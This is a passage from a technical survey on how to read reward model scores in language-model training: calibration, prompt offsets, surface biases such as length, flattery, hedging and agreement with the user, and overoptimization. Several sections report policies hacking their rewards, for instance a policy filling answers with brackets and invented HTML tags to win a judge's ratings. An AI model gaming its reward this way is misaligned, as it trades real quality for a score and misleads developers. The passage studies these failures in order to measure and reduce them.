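*Poolwise* also tested the offset by changing the training loss. Suppose n responses to one prompt have ratings h_j and scores r_j, with errors e_j = r_j − h_j and an average error ē. The mean squared error splits into two parts,

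$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^2.$$

The first part measures error in the differences between responses to the prompt, and the second measures error in their average level. If the ratings are 4, 3, 3 and 2 and the scores are 3, 2, 2 and 1, every error is −1, so the first part is 0 and the second is 1.

The researchers trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the full loss. Another used the average rating of a different prompt as the target for the average score, and the last left out the second part altogether. They trained each version five times at two model sizes and tested it on 1,123 new prompts:

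| Model size | Target for the average score | Average rating of selected 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | From another prompt | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | From another prompt | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The correct target gave the best selection in all five runs at both sizes, although the version without a target was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt. A developer who chose between these models by benchmark accuracy would have picked the worse filter. The two abilities did not conflict in a second experiment using HelpSteer2 preference pairs, where the version with correct targets had both the best selection and the highest accuracy of the three. At the larger size, its selection was 0.18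 points better than that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs.

Even the versions without a target selected far better responses than random selection, which gave 2.85. Ranking responses within prompts explains only part of that advantage. When the researchers centred the scores of a no-target model from the second experiment, its selections got worse by 0.16 points, so its offsets had been helping even though the loss didn't constrain them.

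Score offsets between prompts can be useful without being accurate. On HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Inaccurate offsets also make thresholds unreliable. A threshold set to keep 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of the increase may reflect better responses, since the datasets differ in their sources and annotators, but a developer could not have predicted it from the score alone. With DPA, the share of accepted responses with a rating below 2 rose from about 1% to 8%.

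It is also unclear how much selecting better data helps the model trained on it. *Poolwise* trained policies on data selected by raw scores and by centred scores, and comparisons by two judge models showed no difference between the policies. The test was weak because each policy won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against its starting model.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Reference responses can also be used to rank a response. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's "calibrated reward" as the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting as half. This gives a rank between 0 and 1. "Calibrated" here does not mean that predicted probabilities match observed ones.

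They tested how closely ordinary scores follow these ranks. After training a Bradley–Terry reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, they drew 10 random test prompts, sampled 100 responses to each from the reference policy, and plotted every response's score against its rank. If scores matched ranks, the points for each prompt would fall on the diagonal. For most prompts they were well off it, and the size and shape of the deviation varied between prompts. A score that ranks near the top for one prompt could therefore be middling for another.

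The test is informative about comparisons across prompts, but it is only a scatter plot of ten prompts with no measure of error. Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would fail it, because the gaps between the model's scores are log-odds, which, unlike ranks, need not be evenly spread.

Ranks remove both the offset and the unit, since any increasing transformation of a prompt's scores leaves them unchanged. They need only a sample of reference responses. With K of them, the estimated ranks for a prompt are all within

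$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 100 responses that Balashankar and colleagues used, that is 0.14 at 95% confidence, and often the error will be smaller.

On helpfulness and harmlessness data, training a policy with PPO on ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift from the reference model than several established methods did. On summarisation, the trade-off was similar to theirs. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human labels about 77% of the time. The results were close to those of GRPO, which also compares responses within a prompt but has to sample a new group at each step.

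Ranks are evenly distributed on every prompt, so developers can also reshape them for a particular use. If a product generates four responses and shows the best one, only the top of the range matters. Using e^{10u} as the reward, where u is the rank, gives a response at the 99th percentile about 2.5 times the reward of one at the 90th. For best-of-four sampling, this raised win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best competing method.

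A rank of 0.95 means that the reward model scores the response above 95% of the reference policy's responses to that prompt. If the reference policy does the task very badly, a bad response can still rank at 0.95. Once the trained policy is much better than the reference, most of its responses rank near 1, so the ranks no longer distinguish them. Ranks also preserve the reward model's mistakes. If it scores padding highly, padded responses get high ranks. Like centring, ranking discards differences between prompts, so it is probably a poor way to filter a mixed dataset. This matters less in policy training, because the per-prompt offset doesn't affect which policy is best.

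### Measuring calibration

Reading a score gap as a probability requires the right unit. A gap of 2.2 implies that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 90% of the time, which is a claim that someone can check. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average these differences in proportion to the bin sizes:

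$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, and it is right on 48, or 80%. On the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and it is right on 26, or 65%. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of pairs in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

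A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives a confidence of 70% on every pair and is right on 70% of them has a calibration error of 0, but a developer can't use its confidence to decide which judgements to trust.

### Fitting a curve to score gaps

The simplest repair leaves the reward model alone and learns how to translate its gaps. Peng and colleagues used the formula

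$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(a \cdot \text{gap} + b),$$

and fitted a and b on half of the pairs in the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench. On the other half, their reward model WildReward had a calibration error of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. Larger gaps also went with higher accuracy. Among the roughly 50% of pairs where the gap exceeded 0.2, WildReward was right 87% of the time, against 78% overall. A developer could send the remaining pairs to a person or a stronger model.

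The curve corrects the unit for pairs like the labelled ones it was fitted to. It doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because an offset shared by all of a prompt's scores cancels when one is subtracted from another. The curve may also fail on harder pairs. WildReward's accuracy falls from 78% on normal pairs to 70% on hard ones, where the worse response has a more attractive style. Unless the score gaps shrink by the right amount on hard pairs, a curve fitted to normal pairs will be overconfident on them.

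WildReward has a second anchor, which is meant to make single scores comparable. Peng and colleagues trained it on 186,000 responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and sorted the reaction into levels from 1, explicit rejection, to 4, explicit satisfaction. The reward model predicts the probability that the reaction exceeds each level, and the score is

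$$1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.7, the expected level of the user's reaction.

The researchers tested these scores across prompts by measuring how often, among 948 responses to different queries, a response with a positive reaction outscored one with a negative reaction. WildReward did better than several reward models trained on pairs, but the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and the same labelling method as its training data. On HelpSteer, which shares neither with the training data, *Poolwise* found that WildReward selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, well within the range of the other models, and that centring lowered that average by 0.17 points.

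User reactions are also an imperfect guide to quality, so the meaning of a score trained on them depends on who complained and about what. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no clear feedback and only 1% were positive. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller version of WildReward scored the refusal higher in only 28.5% of the test pairs where refusing was the better response, compared with 90.4% with them.

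### Predicting a rating instead of a score

Another option is to predict a distribution over ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model reads a prompt and a response and assigns probabilities to the digits 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that its digit is higher when each response's digit is drawn independently. If one response is equally likely to get a 7 or a 5, and the other a 6 or a 4, the first wins in three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time. Training on preference pairs raises this probability for the preferred response. A response's score is its average digit, weighted by probability.

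Scores always fall between 1 and 9, but preference pairs alone do not determine what a 7 means. A second version of the model therefore adds a label of bad, normal or good for each response, and training shifts probability towards scores of 1–3 for bad responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. In a test on 100 responses that experts had chosen as good and 100 they had chosen as bad, the first version mostly scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below. With the second version, the good responses' scores moved into the 7–9 range and the bad ones' into 1–3.

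The researchers measured calibration on RewardBench by grouping the digits into the three quality levels and comparing the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The calibration error was 26.7% for the baseline, 10.6% for the version trained on preferences alone, and 5.2% for the version with quality labels. These figures do not show an advantage over Bradley–Terry models, because the baseline appears to be the underlying language model, Qwen2.5-32B, before any reward training. A direct comparison of the two losses on that language model favoured the ordinal one by 1.1% to 2.1%, but this gain was in accuracy rather than calibration.

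In this case, the score is only as reliable as the quality labels that give it meaning. For general data, the labels came from rough AI annotation with simple manual corrections. Adding them improved results on PPE but slightly reduced accuracy on RewardBench at all four model sizes, which the researchers attribute to noise in the labels. A "good" label also has to mean the same thing for a role-playing scene and a piece of code. If annotators grade one kind of task more leniently, the model will learn that leniency as a difference in quality.

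### Correcting scores with chatbot ratings

Human votes on whole chatbots are another source of absolute information. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared reward model scores with the ratings that Chatbot Arena computes from its visitors' votes. The two mostly agreed, but some chatbots, including the small open model Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, scored much higher than their ratings would suggest. These overrated chatbots had all gone through preference training, which may have taught them the features that reward models score highly.

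Arena ratings imply a win rate. If the overrated chatbot has a rating of R_O and a reference chatbot has R_R, the first should win a share of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_R - R_O)/400}}$$

of their comparisons, which is 36% when its rating is 100 points lower. Zhu and colleagues then looked for a constant Δ to add to all of the overrated chatbot's scores, so that the average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) over many prompts equals P. Suppose the reward model implies a win rate of 80% and the gap is the same on every prompt. The gap then has to fall from 1.39 to −0.58, so Δ is about −1.96.

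They applied this to responses from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini to 20,000 prompts. They labeled the response with the higher corrected score in each pair as preferred, then trained the reward model further on these labels. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, and overall accuracy from 69.9% to 71.5%. Training on the same responses without the correction had almost no effect on this model. Across five reward models, the average gain on RM-Bench was 0.7 points. The model with the smallest initial bias got slightly worse, and another improved just as much on average with the uncorrected labels.

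CHARM's constant depends on which chatbot wrote the response. It does not correct prompt offsets, which cancel in s_O − s_R, so the method corrects an error in ranking responses to the same prompt but leaves scores for different prompts as hard to compare as before. Its anchor is a single average, so if a chatbot is overrated for its chatty prose but not for its maths, one constant will correct too little on the prose and too much on the maths. The fit also assumes that the unit is already right, because it passes the gaps through the logistic function. If the gaps are too wide, part of that error will end up in Δ. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their own prompts and according to their own taste, so the implied win rate may not hold for a product with different users.

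## Which qualities does a high score reflect?

Even a score on a well-calibrated scale doesn't show why a response earned it. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two qualities, each rated from 0 to 6:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{style}.$$

If a score is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × style, a correct but clumsy response rated 5 for accuracy and 0 for style scores 3.0, and so does a polished but mostly wrong response rated 1 for accuracy and 6 for style. A rise of 0.6 is just as ambiguous, since it could come from one more point of accuracy or 1.5 more points of style. Real reward models are harder to interpret, because nobody chose their weights and they compute the score from thousands of unnamed numbers in the hidden state.

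### What a preference label leaves open

A label records which response won but not the reason. Suppose that in every training pair, one response is one point more accurate than the other and also 100 words longer, and that annotators choose it 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. A reward model can produce that gap by rewarding accuracy, length or both:

| Score per point of accuracy | Score per 100 words | Predicted preference on training pairs | Predicted preference for the more accurate response when it is 100 words shorter |
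|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

All three models are perfectly calibrated on the training data. Only pairs in which one response has more of the first quality and the other has more of the second can distinguish the models. Real datasets contain some of these pairs, but often not enough to rule out a mixture.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models use for training. When only one of the two responses was formatted as a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The labels don't show whether annotators liked the lists themselves or preferred those responses because they were more thorough.

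### Tests that change one quality at a time

To separate such explanations, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork collection.

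A reward model's preference for a surface feature is an error only where people don't share it. The models preferred longer responses in 60.1% of cases and lists in 89.5%, but people liked the lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

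The amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's, so on average the model favoured features that people slightly disliked. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, which omits the difference in sign. The rewrites can also change more than the intended feature. In their example, a lengthened answer about exercise recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds detail and jargon as well as words.

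Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided part of this problem by using questions with known answers. They tested four recent reward models ranked near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. For each GSM8K maths problem, they generated a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one was padded.

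All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution at chance when solutions were of normal length, and much more often when the correct one was padded. Several of the newer models penalised the padding, so they were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected.

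The researchers also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer contained this hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model gave a higher score to the one without the hedge. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

The researchers also tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. Ideally, the model would never agree with a wrong suggestion and always agree with a correct one:

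| Reward model | Agreement with wrong suggestions | Agreement with correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model favored most of the wrong answers that users suggested, even though it had ranked the correct answer first when there was no suggestion. Its score for an answer therefore depends heavily on what the user believes.

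Fein and colleagues found a weaker link between scores and the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the response's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The test didn't control for response quality, so some of the correlation could arise because certain models write better answers.

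Benchmark accuracy can miss biases such as a preference for longer text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) estimated how the difference in length between two short texts affected five reward models' choices in a test of utilitarian judgement. Each extra token raised the log-odds of choosing a text by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by about 2 to 4. Yet adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03. This can happen when the longer text is the right choice about half the time, because the bias then helps on some pairs and hurts on others.

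### Removing a bias

Some biases can be edited out of a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues took the average hidden state for padded solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every hidden state h before the final layer, with weights w, computed the score:

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

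The correction is large when a response looks verbose (p · h) and the final layer puts a lot of weight on verbosity (w · p). If the final layer penalises verbosity, w · p is negative and the correction raises the score.

For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the newer Llama-based Skywork model, which had penalised long solutions, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the edited models to choose the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for hedging, but none worked for agreement with the user. Lowering agreement with wrong suggestions also lowered agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks, presumably because the hidden state's representations of "agrees with the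 user" and "is correct" overlap.

A longer response is sometimes better, as when a user asks for a detailed explanation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Bu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce length bias, balancing the lengths in the training data and giving the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

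Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained their reward models further on pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The models had not already overvalued lists or flattery, so training against these features made responses that had them score too low. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed either effect.

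### Scores with named parts

Another approach is to build a reward model that reports its ingredients. ArmoRM, one of the models in the *Poolwise* tests, does this. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gave it 19 outputs, each trained to predict one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, honesty, safety or code readability. A second, smaller network reads only the prompt and assigns a weight to each output. The final score is

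$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big),$$

where r_i is an output and g_i its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The λ terms correct for length, because most of the outputs correlated strongly with the verbosity output. Wang and colleagues chose each λ to make that correlation zero on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated responses.

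In the opening example, this design would show the developer the ratings of 5 and 0 as well as the weights of 0.6 and 0.4. ArmoRM was also more accurate on RewardBench, scoring 89.0 compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its hidden states.

The weights make scores for different prompts even harder to compare. Suppose two responses, one to a prompt about explosives and one to a prompt about algebra, both rate 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness. If the weights for safety and helpfulness are 0.8 and 0.2 on the explosives prompt, the first response scores 0.76. If they are 0.1 and 0.9 on the algebra prompt, the second scores 0.27. The developer can see that the weights differ but not why, because the network that sets them learned to do so from ordinary preference pairs.

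The name of each ArmoRM output refers to how a particular group of raters applied a particular rubric. For example, ArmoRM has two outputs for helpfulness. One predicts the ratings of about 200 people in the United States, and the other predicts GPT-4's ratings under different instructions, so Wang and colleagues kept them separate. All 19 outputs are also different weighted sums of the same hidden state, because Wang and colleagues froze the Bradley–Terry model and trained only a linear layer on top of it.

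Ordinary preference pairs aren't enough to check whether a reward model's output measures the quality it is named after. Better responses tend to be more correct, clearer and more helpful all at once, so a "helpfulness" output that actually tracked correctness would still score the preferred response higher in most pairs. An accurate verbosity output might do so in few pairs, because people often don't want the longer response. A fairer test uses pairs that differ clearly in one rated quality and hardly at all in the others. Even then, a correct choice shows that the output responds to that quality but doesn't show that it ignores everything else.

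Some evidence suggests that ArmoRM's qualities overlap. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) computed directions in ArmoRM for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine similarity between pairs of these directions, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, ranged from 0.34 to 0.95. A change to a response that moves ArmoRM's representation of it in the helpfulness direction is therefore likely to move it in the safety or correctness direction as well.

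Ratings of separate qualities can be useful even if they don't explain the overall score. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an overall preference score and a set of attribute scores on one shared hidden state. They report that learning the attributes made the overall score harder to hack on unfamiliar kinds of data. The preference pairs, which are more plentiful than detailed ratings, also improved the attribute scores enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. However, the overall score is not a sum of the attribute scores, so a response could get a high overall score and low attribute scores, and the attributes would not explain the difference.

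Judge models that write explanations show a similar gap. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that they often choose the right response for a poor reason. Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

### Tracing a score through the network

Nadaf's library breaks a score down by the parts of the network that contribute to it. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and the hidden state at the end of a response is the sum of these blocks' contributions. Since the final layer is linear, the score is also a sum, with one term per block. Comparing the terms for two responses shows how many points each block adds to the gap between their scores.

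A large term doesn't mean that the score depends on that block, since other blocks might compensate for its absence. To test this, Nadaf replaced a block's output for one response with its output for the other and reran the rest of the network. On a helpfulness pair scored by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the last feed-forward block had the largest term, 5.60 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31 points, although its term was unremarkable. Across all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.45.

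The correlation, averaged over three pairs for each model, was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These figures are rough because each of the three qualities had only one pair. The large effect of the first block may also be weak evidence about the reward, since swapping an early layer's output is close to swapping the text itself.

Neither measure identifies which quality of the text raised the score. Nadaf tried to do this by extracting directions for six concepts and adding each to the Skywork model's hidden state. All six raised the score, including confidence (0.77 points per unit) and hedging (0.71 points per unit). Those two should have opposite effects if the model scores certainty consistently. The extracted directions probably share something other than the concepts they are named after, so it would be unsafe to conclude that the model rewards confidence.

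### What changes during optimization

A score's meaning also changes when a policy trains on it. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true value and an unrelated error, and both vary equally between responses. Responses that score 4 points above average will then have a true value only 2 points above average, on average, with error accounting for the other 2 points. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for errors as well as quality.

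Training can also lower the true value. In the opening example, suppose the policy starts with responses rated 3 for accuracy and 3 for style, which score 3.0. If style is easier to improve, the policy may shift to responses rated 2 for accuracy and 6 for style. The score rises to 3.6 while accuracy drops. Similarly, when DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a reward model, the reward kept rising while coding performance fell.

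The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Having people judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference pairs labelled by the gold model. They then optimised responses against a proxy, either by picking the best of n samples or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

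The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score on the first curve peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to its starting point when d is 10. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but not a higher gold score, so it gave no more benefit than stopping early.

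For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the 400 samples at which Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall correspond to d = √KL ≈ 2.2. They measured accuracy against known answers instead of a gold model, so the decline doesn't depend on using one reward model to judge another. A gold model makes errors too, and if it rewards the same flaw as the proxy, such as unwarranted confidence, the measured curve will look better than the true one.

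### Learned, rule-based and judge rewards compared

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revisited these findings with several kinds of reward. They start from the idea that errors in a reward often form sharp peaks. If adding a few brackets to a response raises its score by 3 points, the brackets are more likely to have fooled the reward model than to have improved the response. Their method, gradient regularization, steers training away from such peaks by maximising

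$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

where φ stands for the policy's weights and J for its expected reward. The gradient ∇J measures how fast the reward changes as the weights change, so the penalty favours regions where the reward is flat. Computing it requires a second gradient at slightly shifted weights. In one maths experiment, that lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

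The paper also links sharp peaks to the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose two similar responses differ in true value by at most m, but the reward model's scores for them differ by more than K, where K is greater than m. If a share P of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2 P.$$

With K = 3 and m = 1, that is about 0.1 × P. The full argument assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, not text, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiments.

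The first experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, used the gold-model design. The team sampled responses from the policy throughout training and used the gold model to measure how well the training reward model ranked them. The reward model's loss fell late in each training phase, together with the gradient, after the reward had levelled off, rather than growing throughout. The team also periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, a technique called reference resets. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, this raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no strength of the ordinary KL penalty matched its gold score. The damage therefore depends on the path the policy takes as well as how far it moves, although the curves from 2022 might suggest that distance alone is enough to predict it.

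In the next experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final responses. A 3-billion-parameter policy started with a win rate of 26.3% against reference responses. Training raised it to 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The KL penalty helped even though the researchers also stopped each run early, contrary to what Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found. This suggests that the earlier result isn't general, though the set-ups differ too much to refute it.

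For maths, the team trained policies on GSM8K with either a rule that checked the final answer or a judge, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. These are the accuracies on test problems, as measured by the rule:

| Training | Rule, 0.5-billion policy | Rule, 1.5-billion policy | Judge, 0.5-billion policy | Judge, 1.5-billion policy |
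|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, training with the judge reduced the larger policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the runs with the smaller policy, the judge's ratings rose steeply while accuracy peaked early. The policy filled its responses with brackets and invented HTML tags. By then, a high rating no longer indicated a correct answer, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, but training with the judge still produced worse policies than training with the rule. This judge was small, and stronger ones gave better results.

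The rule-based reward was also a sum of points for a correct answer and points for the required format. Without regularization, the smaller policy optimized mainly for the format and ended up less accurate. But the developer can log the two parts separately, because ordinary code computes each one.

An average reward can hide differences between prompts even when the rule makes no mistakes. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the team grouped the questions by how often the initial policy had solved similar ones. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of unregularized training, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularization, both groups improved. The researchers call the unregularized result reward hacking, but the rule was still measuring correctness.

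Ackermann and colleagues note that gradient regularization offers no protection where a reward is wrong over a wide, flat region, and could even push the policy there. Among the biases described earlier, the penalty for hedging looks more like a broad error than a narrow one, because Fein and colleagues measured it in all five reward models and across several kinds of question. A policy could probably learn to sound certain without gradient regularization preventing it.

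## When is a rule-based reward the better choice?

When a rule checks final answers, a reward of 1 can only mean that the response passed the check. If the result looks wrong, a developer can look up the extracted answer, the reference answer and the code that compared them. This makes rule-based rewards easier to interpret than reward model scores, but only for tasks where a simple check captures what the developer wants.

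### Reading a pass rate

The average of a set of 0/1 rewards is the share of responses that passed. If a training step samples 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and 384 of the 512 rewards are 1, the average is 0.75 and the pass rate is 75%. Averaging over the responses to one prompt estimates the probability that the policy solves that problem. An average reward model score of 0.75 can't be read as a pass rate or as a probability of success.

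A pass also means the same thing at step 100 and step 10,000 of training, because the same code checks both responses. A reward model's weights usually stay fixed too, but its scores track quality less closely as the policy learns to exploit the model's errors.

Problems still differ in difficulty, so a batch of harder problems lowers the pass rate even if the policy hasn't got worse. Developers avoid this by tracking a fixed set of problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* gives results on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, grouped into five levels of difficulty. During training, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level and from about 78% to 95% on the next. Accuracy on the easiest level was sometimes slightly lower than on harder ones. DeepSeek traced this to one or two unsolved problems, mainly in geometry, out of only 43 at that level.

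Small samples make pass rates noisy. If a policy solves a problem half the time, the standard error of the pass rate over 16 responses is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 12.5 percentage points. Developers also need to log the raw rewards, because the advantages that GRPO computes from them average 0 in every group.

### Adding rules together

Combining several rules makes the total harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was a sum of two parts with equal weight,

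$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where the format reward checks that the response puts its reasoning inside designated tags. If each part pays 1 for a pass, the possible totals are:

| Answer | Format | Sum | Format counts only if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

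When a reward adds one point for a right answer and one for the right format, a sum of 1 can mean a right answer in the wrong format or a wrong answer in the right one. Averages are ambiguous too, since a policy that gets 60% of answers and 60% of formats right averages 1.2, and so does one that gets 20% of answers and all formats right. Logging the two parts separately lets the developer tell these cases apart, but the policy still trains on the sum. If half of a group's responses have only the right answer and the other half have only the right format, all of them get a reward of 1 and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

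One remedy, shown in the last column, is to give format points only when the answer is correct. Any total above 0 then means the answer was right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends this kind of condition when a policy hacks a reward with several parts, and describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The drawback is that a policy that can't yet solve any problems gets no reward for learning the format.

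Penalties also make the average reward harder to interpret. *Tülu 3* gave 10 points for a correct response and deducted 10 if a response reached the length limit without finishing. An average of 5 could mean that 50% of responses were correct and none were cut off, or that 60% were correct and 10% were cut off.

### Which tasks suit a rule?

A rule is usually the better choice if four conditions hold:

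- A reference answer or an executable test exists.
- Passing the check nearly always means that the response succeeded.
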